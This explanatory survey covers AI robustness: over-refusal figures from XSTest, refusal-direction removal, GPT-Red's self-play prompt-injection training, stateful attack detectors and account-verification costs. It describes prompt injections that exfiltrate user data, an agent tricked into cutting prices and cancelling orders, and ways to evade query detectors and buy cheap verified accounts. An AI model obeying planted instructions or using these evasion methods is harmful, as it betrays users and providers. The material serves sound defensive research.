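A model that has learned to refuse more will also refuse some harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers measure this with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Coalson and Hong gave 50 of them to each of their models. Each cell in this table shows the percentage of those prompts that the model answered, followed by the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks.

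| Model | No extra training | Continuous | Latent | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 / 14.2 | 20 / 8.8 | 10 / 1.3 | 46 / 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 / 10.9 | 18 / 3.0 | 60 / 2.0 | 92 / 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98 / 40.9 | 64 / 3.4 | 76 / 3.3 | 88 / 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 / 47.5 | 72 / 6.6 | 74 / 3.2 | 76 / 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 / 28.5 | 58 / 1.0 | 86 / 0.6 | 96 / 1.1 |

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and 1% of them are harmless but sound harmful. The original Llama-3-8B would wrongly refuse about 200 of these. After continuous training, it would refuse 8,200 of them.

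The last column is Coalson and Hong's own method. It starts from the observation that refusal in many models depends heavily on one direction in the activations. To estimate this direction $r$, one subtracts the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. One can then remove it from any state $h$ by computing

$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}\,r.$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). When Coalson and Hong did this to four models, the models began to answer harmful requests. All six attacks also weakened activity along this direction by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call such a model fail-open because the failure of one component is enough to let harmful requests through.

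Fail-closed training builds in spare components over ten rounds. Each round has the same steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it, together with every direction from earlier rounds, from the model's states on harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse those requests anyway, while keeping its output on harmless requests close to the original model's.

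The model can't use a direction that the trainer has removed, so it has to learn another way to refuse. This seems to work, since removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to only 1%. In a variant where each round removed only the latest direction, the share rose to 97%. But the last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests, so the later rounds must have changed the model in some way that single directions don't capture.

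Across all five models, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time after fail-closed training and 2.1% after latent training, a difference that could be chance. The method's large reduction in over-refusal is a stronger result, but it may be somewhat smaller in practice, because training on 200 other XSTest prompts prepared the models for this kind of test. On Gemma-2-9B, one of the six attacks still succeeded 21.5% of the time.

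An attack success rate near 1% is promising but preliminary. Nobody designed these attacks to target fail-closed training, and adaptive attacks have defeated most published defences for language models.

### Overfitting to known attack styles

A model trained to resist known jailbreaks often remains vulnerable to other kinds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, show this with AlphaSteer, a defence that pushes a model's internal states towards refusal while it runs. They trained it on GCG attacks alone, then scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 100%. The score was 8.8% under GCG and averaged 32.3% under five other kinds of attack. When they added two of those five to the training set, the average for the remaining three was still 29.6%. The score under PAIR, one of the five, fell from 36% to 8% only when training covered all six kinds.

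Their remedy is related to latent adversarial training. They start from the model's state as it refuses a harmful request, and search for directions in which shifting that state reliably causes large changes in later layers. Many of these shifts turn the refusal into compliance. In one model with 7 billion weights, an average of 267 out of 512 such directions jailbroke the model for a given request, and finding them required no examples of real jailbreaks. A small add-on network then learns to push the altered states back towards refusal, while they keep searching for directions that are harder to correct. On three models, six kinds of real attack mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time.

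Training methods that work on a model's internals are suited to defending small open models against jailbreaks. An agent that browses the web faces a wider range of attacks, since anyone whose text it reads can try a prompt injection, and the user's account can't be used to identify who planted the text. OpenAI has therefore relied on automated red-teaming, in which one model attacks another to find its weaknesses. In December 2025, OpenAI gave its Atlas browser agent a newly adversarially trained model after automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injections. In July 2026, it described a much larger version of this approach.

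### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that human testers and fixed collections of attacks don't provide enough variety, so models overfit to the patterns they contain. Their solution is self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other. Take the assistant that searches for an apartment. One round goes roughly like this:

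1. **Environment.** The system picks a task from the ordinary training of OpenAI's models, here the apartment search, along with its files and one of the defender models.
2. **Attack point and goal.** It selects something that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one listing. It gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the assistant send the user's private data to an outside address.
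3. **Attacker.** The attacker writes a draft, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. It can repeat this many times before it submits a final version. The system discards the trial runs.
4. **Validity check.** Programs and other language models check that the attack follows the rules. Rewriting a listing is allowed, but tampering with the search tool isn't. An invalid attack earns nothing.
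5. **Defender.** The system inserts the attack into the listing, and the defender carries on with the search from there.
6. **Rewards.** The attacker earns a reward if the private data goes out. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instruction and still finds an apartment.
7. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that behaviour which earned a reward becomes more likely.

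The attacker takes the place of PGD, but it retains what worked, whereas PGD starts afresh with every batch. The reward for finishing the task replaces the utility loss, so an assistant that refused to read any listings would be very safe but would get no reward for the search.

The validity check matters because models trained with reinforcement learning exploit loopholes in their scoring. In the jailbreak tasks, a language model scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. An attacker could get a high score by putting the forbidden material in its own prompt and asking for a translation. The system rejects such attacks because they would give a real user nothing new.

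Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on one narrow style that worked against it. With many defenders, each robust in different ways, the attacker had to look for each one's weakness. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders and found that many of the attacks that worked on one didn't transfer to the other eight.

They also tested whether training the attacker produced a better defender. In smaller experiments, they trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could practice on its target, and an attacker that learned during self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks it hadn't seen.

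The final run started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety run of its kind. Continuous training of a small model takes minutes, and few of the organisations that can do that have enough computing power to repeat OpenAI's run. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because a model this good at attacks would be useful to attackers.

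### GPT-Red compared with people

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by rebuilding the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while people found one in 13%.

Persistence probably explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could first test attacks on the target. GPT-Red, which had trained with that testing tool, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't.

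GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The agent treated the messages as coming from an administrator.

### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI had the finished GPT-Red write injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in GPT-Red's final run. The results depend greatly on the test. In this table, a direct injection is a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, and an indirect injection is one in material that the model reads.

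| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% failed (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain held out of training | Between just over 50% and 89% failed |

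The first row is the least informative about new attackers, because GPT-Red also wrote the training attacks. The human attacks were a fixed list that nobody adapted to GPT-5.6. The last row is the best guide to unfamiliar attacks. For some of these tests, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half, and for others they left out all software tasks. GPT-5.6 did far better than it had at the start of training, but a large share of these attacks still worked. The tests were harsh, and grading errors made it impossible for any model to score 100% on some of them.

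Resistance to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had trained less, didn't improve as much as resistance to injections. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the versions released in August, reports that they resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as recent predecessors. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) It also reports that they scored perfectly against known injections in connected services such as email, but a version of GPT-5.5 had already done so. A test can't show which model is more robust once they all score close to 100%.

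OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about 18 times fewer succeeded. Astra also improved against multi-turn jailbreaks from attackers quite different from the ones OpenAI used in training, which is better evidence of robustness than another good result against GPT-Red.

### Images bring the gradient back

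A model that accepts images is exposed to PGD again, because an attacker with the weights can adjust pixels to make it produce a chosen sentence. GPT-Red had little training on images. Reasoning for longer before answering often helps a model resist text attacks, but *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which it lowered the success rate of altered images against an OpenAI model only from 46% to 39%.

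They suggest that a model first needs enough robustness to understand the attacked picture. To test this, they compared three versions of the same kind of model with different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained a line of text that the attacker wanted the model to repeat, and PGD altered the pixels to make the model more likely to repeat it. In half of the runs, the prompt told the model to ignore text in the picture. This instruction didn't help the version without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. For the most robust version, the instruction raised the attacker's loss, which is higher when the attack is further from success, from 12.4 to 21.1.

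Adversarial training is more valuable because it allows other defences to work. Under attack, the most robust version of the model answered 61% of a set of questions about photographs correctly, while the ordinary version answered none correctly. However, the robust version had been trained on attacks from the start, using pictures collected from across the web, which takes far more work than adding a safety instruction to a prompt.

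### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem, because attackers try more than once. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single injection succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

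If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% before the tenth attempt. Some scenarios must therefore be much harder to attack than others. At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, 200 independent tries would succeed at least once about 34% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower for the same reason. But the attacker may not need to succeed with any particular user. If a million agents read pages with planted instructions of average strength, about 2,100 would follow them.

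Anthropic's later models did better. The firm Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the system card of Claude Fable 5, released in June, and found that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, released alongside it, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside testing company. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the tasks and attackers differ. They also describe whole models, so we can't tell from them how much adversarial training contributed.

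### Refusals in commercial models

The damage that continuous training did to small models doesn't seem inevitable in large ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and, in its Astra card, reports safer answers to harmful requests and fewer refusals of harmless ones. Rewarding the defender for finishing its task is a plausible reason. But OpenAI tested its own models, and the trade-off persists in some models. In tests of coding requests related to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

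OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests when the system has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. A security researcher who hasn't been flagged can then get help that the model would refuse a flagged user. This reduces over-refusal for most users, but it depends on the provider noticing which users are dangerous, and a wrongly flagged user loses legitimate help.

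## Detecting an attack from one account's queries

A provider has to identify dangerous users before it can treat them differently. Anyone who searches for an adversarial example by querying an image classifier keeps sending almost the same picture. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones to find this repetition.

### Why the queries look alike

An attacker who sees only labels may want to alter a picture of a dog so that the model calls it a cat. NES, one of two standard attacks that Chen and colleagues tested, starts from a picture of a cat and moves it gradually towards the dog while the model still labels it "cat". To estimate the gradient for each move, NES adds noise to the current picture in four different ways. The model returns no confidence scores, so NES estimates its confidence in "cat" for each noisy version by sending 50 slight variations and counting how many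 are labelled "cat". Each move therefore takes about 200 queries. The variations change each colour value by at most 0.001 of the full range, or about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

The other standard attack, the Boundary Attack, also starts from the cat, but it tries small random moves along the model's decision boundary instead of estimating a gradient. It follows each move with a small step towards the dog.

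Neither attack can spread its queries far apart, because each works by testing how the model behaves close to one picture. When Chen and colleagues made the Boundary Attack's steps large enough to escape detection, it stopped finding adversarial examples. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that the average distance between consecutive attack queries on ImageNet was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen photographs.

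### The detector

Chen and colleagues' detector runs alongside the classifier and keeps a separate history for each account:

1. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 stored queries from the same account whose lists are closest to the new one, and averages the 50 distances.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack.
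4. The provider cancels the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query gave them away. The detector then clears the account's history.

The encoder is there because distance between pixels is a poor guide to similarity when an attacker can slightly shift or rotate a picture. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures with the loss

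$$\|e_i-e_p\|^2+\max\left(0,\;10-\|e_j-e_n\|^2\right).$$

Here $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the encodings of a picture and a slightly altered copy of it, and the first term reduces the distance between them. $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the encodings of two unrelated pictures, and the second term increases the distance between them until its square reaches 10. Storing encodings instead of pictures also saves space and reduces the harm to users' privacy.

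The detector's threshold is set so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone sent them all in random order. Averaging over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same error rate, which forces attackers to make their queries more varied. But the detector can't flag anyone until it has that many queries to compare. The benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours, so the detector uses 50.

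### Detections per adversarial example

Chen and colleagues counted how often the detector flagged an attack before the attack produced one adversarial example, which is roughly the number of accounts the attacker needs. The attacks could change each value by up to 0.05 of the colour range, or nearly 13/255. The last column shows the number of queries per detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
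|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, varying the brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, disguised by an auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack, disguised by an auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Substitute model trained on the target's answers | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The detector must store 50 queries before it can flag the next one, so it can make at most one detection every 51 queries. It detected both standard attacks at nearly that rate.

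The other four rows are adaptive attacks. Most use query blinding, in which the attacker alters each query to look different from the previous ones while aiming to keep the same label. Simple changes, such as adjusting brightness, didn't help. The attack using them triggered far fewer detections than standard NES only because Chen and colleagues had also cut the number of variations per version from 50 to 2, which reduced the number of queries. The auto-encoder, a network trained to produce varied versions of a picture that keep its label, let the attacker send nearly three times as many queries per account. The detector's encoder was essential against this attack, since a detector that compared pixels directly caught it only 12 times instead of 97.

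The counts are averages over successful attempts, so they understate how many accounts an attacker would need. If a failed auto-encoder attack used as many accounts as a successful one, the attacker would need about 128 accounts per adversarial example. The substitute-model attack has the lowest count, at 82 detections, but it fails six times out of seven, so under the same assumption it would need nearly 600 accounts per success.

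Returning confidence scores makes detection much harder. Chen and colleagues found a form of query blinding that defeated their detector when the model returned scores, so a provider that relies on detection should return only labels.

### The price of staying undetected

An attacker might prefer to keep one account and never trigger the detector. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of this for an attacker who somehow knows in advance which queries the detector would flag. At the time, Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries to its image-recognition service. Without a detector, the auto-encoder attack would cost

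$$13{,}400 \times \$0.0015 \approx \$20.$$

Now suppose the detector remembers each account's last 10,000 queries. Just before each of the 97 detections, the attacker sends 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the suspicious ones out of the history. The cost rises to

$$97 \times 10{,}000 \times \$0.0015 \approx \$1{,}500.$$

Each refill costs $15, so this strategy is only worthwhile if a new account costs more than that. If accounts are cheaper, the attacker will let the provider cancel them and open new ones. On a photo site where uploads are free, the attacker wouldn't pay the $1,500, but an account that uploads nearly a million pictures would attract attention for other reasons.

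The detector could instead store queries for a fixed time. If it stores them for 100 hours, an attacker who avoids each detection by waiting for the history to expire needs 9,700 hours, or more than a year. Even a user who sent the maximum of 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 gigabytes, which cost the provider $0.14 a month to store.

A detector with a short memory gives much weaker protection. Eykholt and colleagues tested one that remembered only 50 queries against attackers who sent harmless pictures between their attack queries. They report that the attack's success rate approached 100% once the attacker put more than 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds. However, the attacker has to guess how many queries the detector remembers, and guessing too low exposes the attack.

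### Attacks without near-duplicates

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, which leaves the detector nothing to compare. To prepare the model for these examples, Chen and colleagues combined the detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated against other, fixed models as well as against itself. They used three fixed networks of different depths and generated each attack in a single step of 0.05.

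They then built transfer attacks on a fourth network, which they had trained on the same pictures as the target to give the attacker as much advantage as possible. The Carlini–Wagner attack in this table is slower and usually stronger than the single-step FGSM.

| Model | Error on unaltered pictures | FGSM success | Carlini–Wagner success, any wrong label | Carlini–Wagner success, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
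| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

Transfer attacks that aimed for any wrong label succeeded about as often as the model makes mistakes without an attack. But the error rate on unaltered pictures nearly doubled. At a million uploads a day, the photo site would mislabel 68,000 more of them.

That estimate of the accuracy lost to robust training is probably out of date. The leading robust model on RobustBench mislabels only 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, though its perturbation budget is smaller and its training took far more computation.

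Adversarial training also makes attacks easier to detect, because the attacker has to make more attempts, and each one is another chance to catch them. In Eykholt and colleagues' simulations, the Blacklight detector caught 76 of 100 Square Attacks on an ordinary model and 87 on an adversarially trained one. For PGD, the number rose from 59 to 93. The PGD result is less relevant to a hosted service, because PGD requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them can work offline.

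An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through can avoid sending near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who sends unrelated pictures should find a misclassified one after about 13. On the photo site, a user with a large collection of violent pictures could upload them all. The filter would catch most of them, and the site could act on those violations, but the similarity detector wouldn't flag the uploads.

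The same idea does help against some attempts to copy a model, because some copying methods make each query by slightly changing an earlier one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) cites a detector called SEAT that can force a thief to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

### False alarms

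An error rate of 0.1% per query becomes a high error rate per user. If errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags an honest user at least once in 1,000 queries is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

Suppose a service has 100 attackers and 100,000 honest users who each send 1,000 queries, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of honest queries. A provider that cancels accounts at the first flag would ban about 63,000 honest users. Even if it caught every attacker, more than 99.8% of the cancelled accounts would belong to honest users. To keep each honest user's risk of a ban at 1%, the error rate per query would have to be a hundred times lower, about 0.001%.

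The independence assumption is wrong because real users send bursts of similar pictures, such as 60 shots of the same birthday cake. False alarms would therefore fall repeatedly on the same people, and fewer than 63% of users might ever see one. Chen and colleagues' false-alarm rate of 0.1% also comes from a stream of 50,000 unrelated pictures. A user with 1,000 varied pictures has fewer close matches than that stream, while one who uploads a burst has many more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate, but point out that some earlier detectors of adversarial examples accepted about 5%.

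A provider could wait for several flags, say five, before it cancels an account. If errors are independent, only about 0.4% of honest users would get five or more flags in 1,000 queries. But waiting for the fifth flag would also reduce the number of accounts the best adaptive attack needs from 97 to about 19. This compromise works well if accounts are expensive and badly if they are nearly free.

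### Fingerprints that work across accounts

Blacklight, the system that Li, Shan and colleagues built, doesn't depend on accounts at all. It compares each query with recent queries from every user, so an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. Comparing the pictures themselves would be far too slow. It took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

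1. Round every value in the picture to a multiple of 50 on the 0 to 255 scale, which removes most tiny changes.
2. Put all the values in one row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
3. Compute a hash of each run. This is a number that depends on the run and on a secret value, and nobody can work backwards from it to the run.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
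5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any earlier fingerprint.

Each value belongs to at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so changing one value replaces, on average, about a third of one hash in the fingerprint. Nearly identical pictures therefore have nearly identical fingerprints, while unrelated pictures rarely share many hashes. Searching 100,000 fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and storing a million takes about two gigabytes.

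Blacklight rejects a query it flags but leaves the account open. Li, Shan and colleagues argue that a ban is a heavy penalty for a false alarm and that an attacker with many accounts can ignore it. Rejection works only if the detector catches nearly every attack query, because each one that gets through gives the attacker information. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 69% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of those from four other attacks. With rejection turned on, no attack on any of four datasets succeeded within 100,000 queries.

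In the same tests, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged less than 2% of the attack queries, and attackers who carried on after each detection succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because this older detector clears its history after each flag and needs 50 new queries before the next. It can therefore never flag more than one query in 51, or just under 2%. That rate may be enough if each flag closes the attacker's account, but the detector is almost useless if new accounts are free.

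Blacklight deletes its fingerprints regularly, for example once a day, to save space and change the secret value. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next deletion would need about three years, even with the fastest attack. Larger changes to the picture are a more practical problem, since a photo site doesn't limit how much users alter their pictures. When attackers could alter values by up to 0.2 instead of 0.05, the detection rate fell to 40% for two of the five attacks. Lowering the number of matching hashes required from 25 to 15 restored detection to 95% for one of them, but left the other at 40% and raised the false alarm rate to 0.74%.

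Attackers who do most of their work on a substitute model might send only a few queries to the target. To imitate this, Li, Shan and colleagues kept just ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected at least 91% of attacks for three attack types, but only 48% and 31% for the other two.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on the pictures. Li, Shan and colleagues measured a rate below 0.1% on standard test sets. Eykholt and colleagues found no false matches among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. But in *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fed Blacklight frames from ordinary videos of faces, and it flagged 31.68% of them. PIHA, a 2023 detector that compares a different kind of fingerprint, flagged 23.66%.

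The video result is a better guide for services where people send similar pictures, because collections of landmark photographs contain many views of the same building but rarely two frames taken a fraction of a second apart. Comparing queries across accounts is a further problem on a photo site, where thousands of people may upload the same popular picture. The site could ignore exact copies, since an attacker learns nothing new from sending the same picture twice, but cropped or recompressed copies would still look suspicious.

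### The adaptive attack of 2023

In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues published an adaptive attack on this kind of detector. It uses the detector's rejections to find how different the queries need to be to avoid detection, then adjusts an existing attack to match. Detectors such as Blacklight had kept the success rate of standard attacks at almost 0%. The adaptive attack raised it to 99% or more, according to Li, Zhang and colleagues. In their own tests with six attacks and up to four datasets, the average success rate was 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

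Chen and colleagues considered a similar danger in 2019. Under their scheme, an attacker learns about the detector only when the provider cancels an account, and they calculated that each cancellation reveals about 5.6 bits of information. They expected an attacker to need thousands of accounts to learn enough. Blacklight avoids harsh penalties for honest users by rejecting queries without cancelling the account, but this gives an attacker immediate feedback on every query. A provider could combine the two approaches by rejecting suspicious queries at first and cancelling accounts that collect too many rejections.

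Making the threshold stricter isn't an easy way out. Hooda and Mangaokar, who also worked on the 2023 attack, studied the limits of such detectors with several colleagues. In their simplest model, the detector divides the space of all pictures into cells and flags any query that falls into the same cell as an earlier one. Let $F$ be the false-alarm rate and $E$ the chance that the attacker's random noise moves a picture from the centre of its cell into another cell. The share of attack queries that the detector catches, $D$, then has the limit

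$$D \le 1-E\,(1-F).$$

If $E$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.001, the detector catches at most 50.05% of attack queries. Raising $F$ to 0.01 without changing $E$ lifts the limit only to 50.5%. The real conflict comes from the size of the cells. Larger cells make it harder for noise to leave them, so $E$ falls, but they also put more unrelated pictures together, so $F$ rises. (The published formula for $E$ requires every value to leave its range, although one is enough. This makes the stated limit looser than necessary but still correct.)

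Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on samples of up to a million pictures. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and this trade-off worsened as the attacker's noise grew. More noise also makes the attack less effective, because queries that are further apart give a poorer estimate of the gradient and each step then reduces the model's accuracy less. The 2023 attack succeeded, so attackers could find noise large enough to avoid detection and small enough to be useful.

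### Looking at whole sequences

Li, Zhang and colleagues counter the attack by judging a chain of related queries together. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough, and gives the link a weight equal to their similarity. It then adds up the weights in each connected group. Suppose an attacker keeps every similarity at 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5. No single query would trigger Blacklight, but a chain of 500 such queries has a total weight of about 150, while three vaguely similar holiday pictures might total 0.8.

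A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high totals. A small neural network then checks the shape of each group, because attacks tend to produce a cluster of trials around one picture, then a step, then another cluster. Without this second check, the average false-alarm rate in one set of experiments rose from zero to 5.29%.

The method cut the adaptive attack's average success rate to 4.08%. It did worst on CIFAR-10, where two versions of the attack succeeded 20% and 18% of the time. Those versions sometimes found an adversarial example within ten queries, but the system only examines groups of more than 15. The method wrongly flagged 0.23% of the video frames, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight. If errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 frames would still have a 90% chance of at least one rejection. Wrongly rejecting a frame is a minor nuisance, but wrongly cancelling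 an account would be serious.

The 4.08% is probably too optimistic. Feng and colleagues designed their attack against detectors that compare single queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their neural network on the standard versions of the same six attacks. They argue that attackers couldn't hide the shape of a whole sequence of queries without ruining the attack, but they didn't build an attack that tries to hide it.

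*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a system that checks the model's answers as well as the pictures. An attacker chooses each query in response to the previous answers, so the model's confidence in the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. The researchers expect that confidence to vary without a pattern across similar but harmless pictures. The system first collects similar queries, using a loose threshold and some secret randomness. Once it has at least 15, it tests whether each confidence score is correlated with the ones before it. The provider can do this even if users see only labels, because the model computes the scores anyway.

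The system caught nearly all the attack queries in their tests, with an average detection rate of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, none of the queries it flagged on CIFAR-10 and 6% of those on ImageNet were harmless, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. These are shares of the flagged queries, so they can't be compared with Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.1%, which is a share of all harmless queries. The system also raised no false alarms on 100 sequences of successive surveillance images for either dataset, although the scores might be expected to drift in real video too, as when a car slowly crosses the picture. Other kinds of footage could be harder.

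Lee and colleagues also ran two versions of the 2023 attack against the part of their system that compares pictures, using 20 images from each dataset. None succeeded within 50,000 queries, but with so few images, the true success rate for each version could still be as high as about 14%. Their attacks may also have been weak, because on CIFAR-10 they never beat Blacklight either, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues got past it 82% and 98% of the time with the same two kinds of attack and twice as many queries. The ImageNet result is more convincing, because the attacks beat Blacklight there in 35% and 55% of cases. Lee and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to hide the drift in the scores.

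## Verifying who holds an account, and what it costs users

Closing an attacker's account achieves little if a new one costs a few cents. Chen and colleagues therefore counted detections per adversarial example and did not assume a price for an account. That price depends mostly on what the provider asks for at sign-up.

### What each check tells the provider

If there is no login, the provider sees little more than the network address behind each request. Many people can share one address, and one person can use thousands. Some attackers rent residential proxies, which pass their traffic through ordinary household connections. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, these connections often have little or no history of abuse, so blocking them is risky for honest users. (Okta sells login software, and its post recommends its own products.)

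An email login lets the provider link an account's requests from one day to the next. It shows only that the person can read mail at some address, and email addresses are free. Okta looked at sign-ups to an AI video service with a free trial and found over 105,000 attempts, probably by bots, from 251 network addresses, or about 420 per address. Some of the sign-ups used disposable email domains.

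A phone check sends a code by text message, so the account holder needs a working number. Vendors run banks of SIM cards and sell the codes. Researchers followed this market for a year, and University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of passing one check by country:

| Country of the number | Price |
|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 |
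| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| Japan | $4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Those prices don't protect a provider that accepts numbers from every country, because attackers can buy the cheapest ones. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

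These purchases don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap in bulk but often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms block them. If a buyer paid the US average of $0.26 for every attempt and 21% worked, each success would cost about $1.24. Refusing virtual numbers is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't make accounts expensive.

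A provider that asks for a payment card learns that a bank or card company has some record of the holder, and it can see when several accounts use the same card. An attacker can get around this check with stolen or prepaid cards, or by buying an account that someone else set up. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop that charges between £5 and €300 for Google advertising accounts with an established reputation.

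Free credit can be worth more than an account costs to open. In July 2026, Amazon gave new cloud customers $100 that they could spend on AI models, and another $100 if they completed certain tasks. Someone who opens such an account for a dollar can get far more than a dollar's worth of AI use, even if the provider closes the account within a week.

Verifying an organisation gives the provider a legal name, an address and usually a registration number to compare with official records. Registering a shell company takes time and leaves a paper trail, so this check is harder for an attacker to pass than a phone number check. But it does not verify each user within the organisation, as an analyst said of OpenAI's scheme in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). For a company with 5,000 employees, the provider has only the company's name.

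The strictest common check asks for a government ID and a live selfie. The provider or its contractor gets a name, a date of birth and a face, and can refuse to let the same person verify twice. People try to beat the camera with masks and deepfakes, as ID.me found in 2020. They can also pay someone else to sit in front of it. A commenter in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, complains that anyone can do this and that the check therefore mostly burdens honest developers. Verified accounts are also sold. DomainTools found a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts with a category for accounts that had apparently passed China's real-name check.

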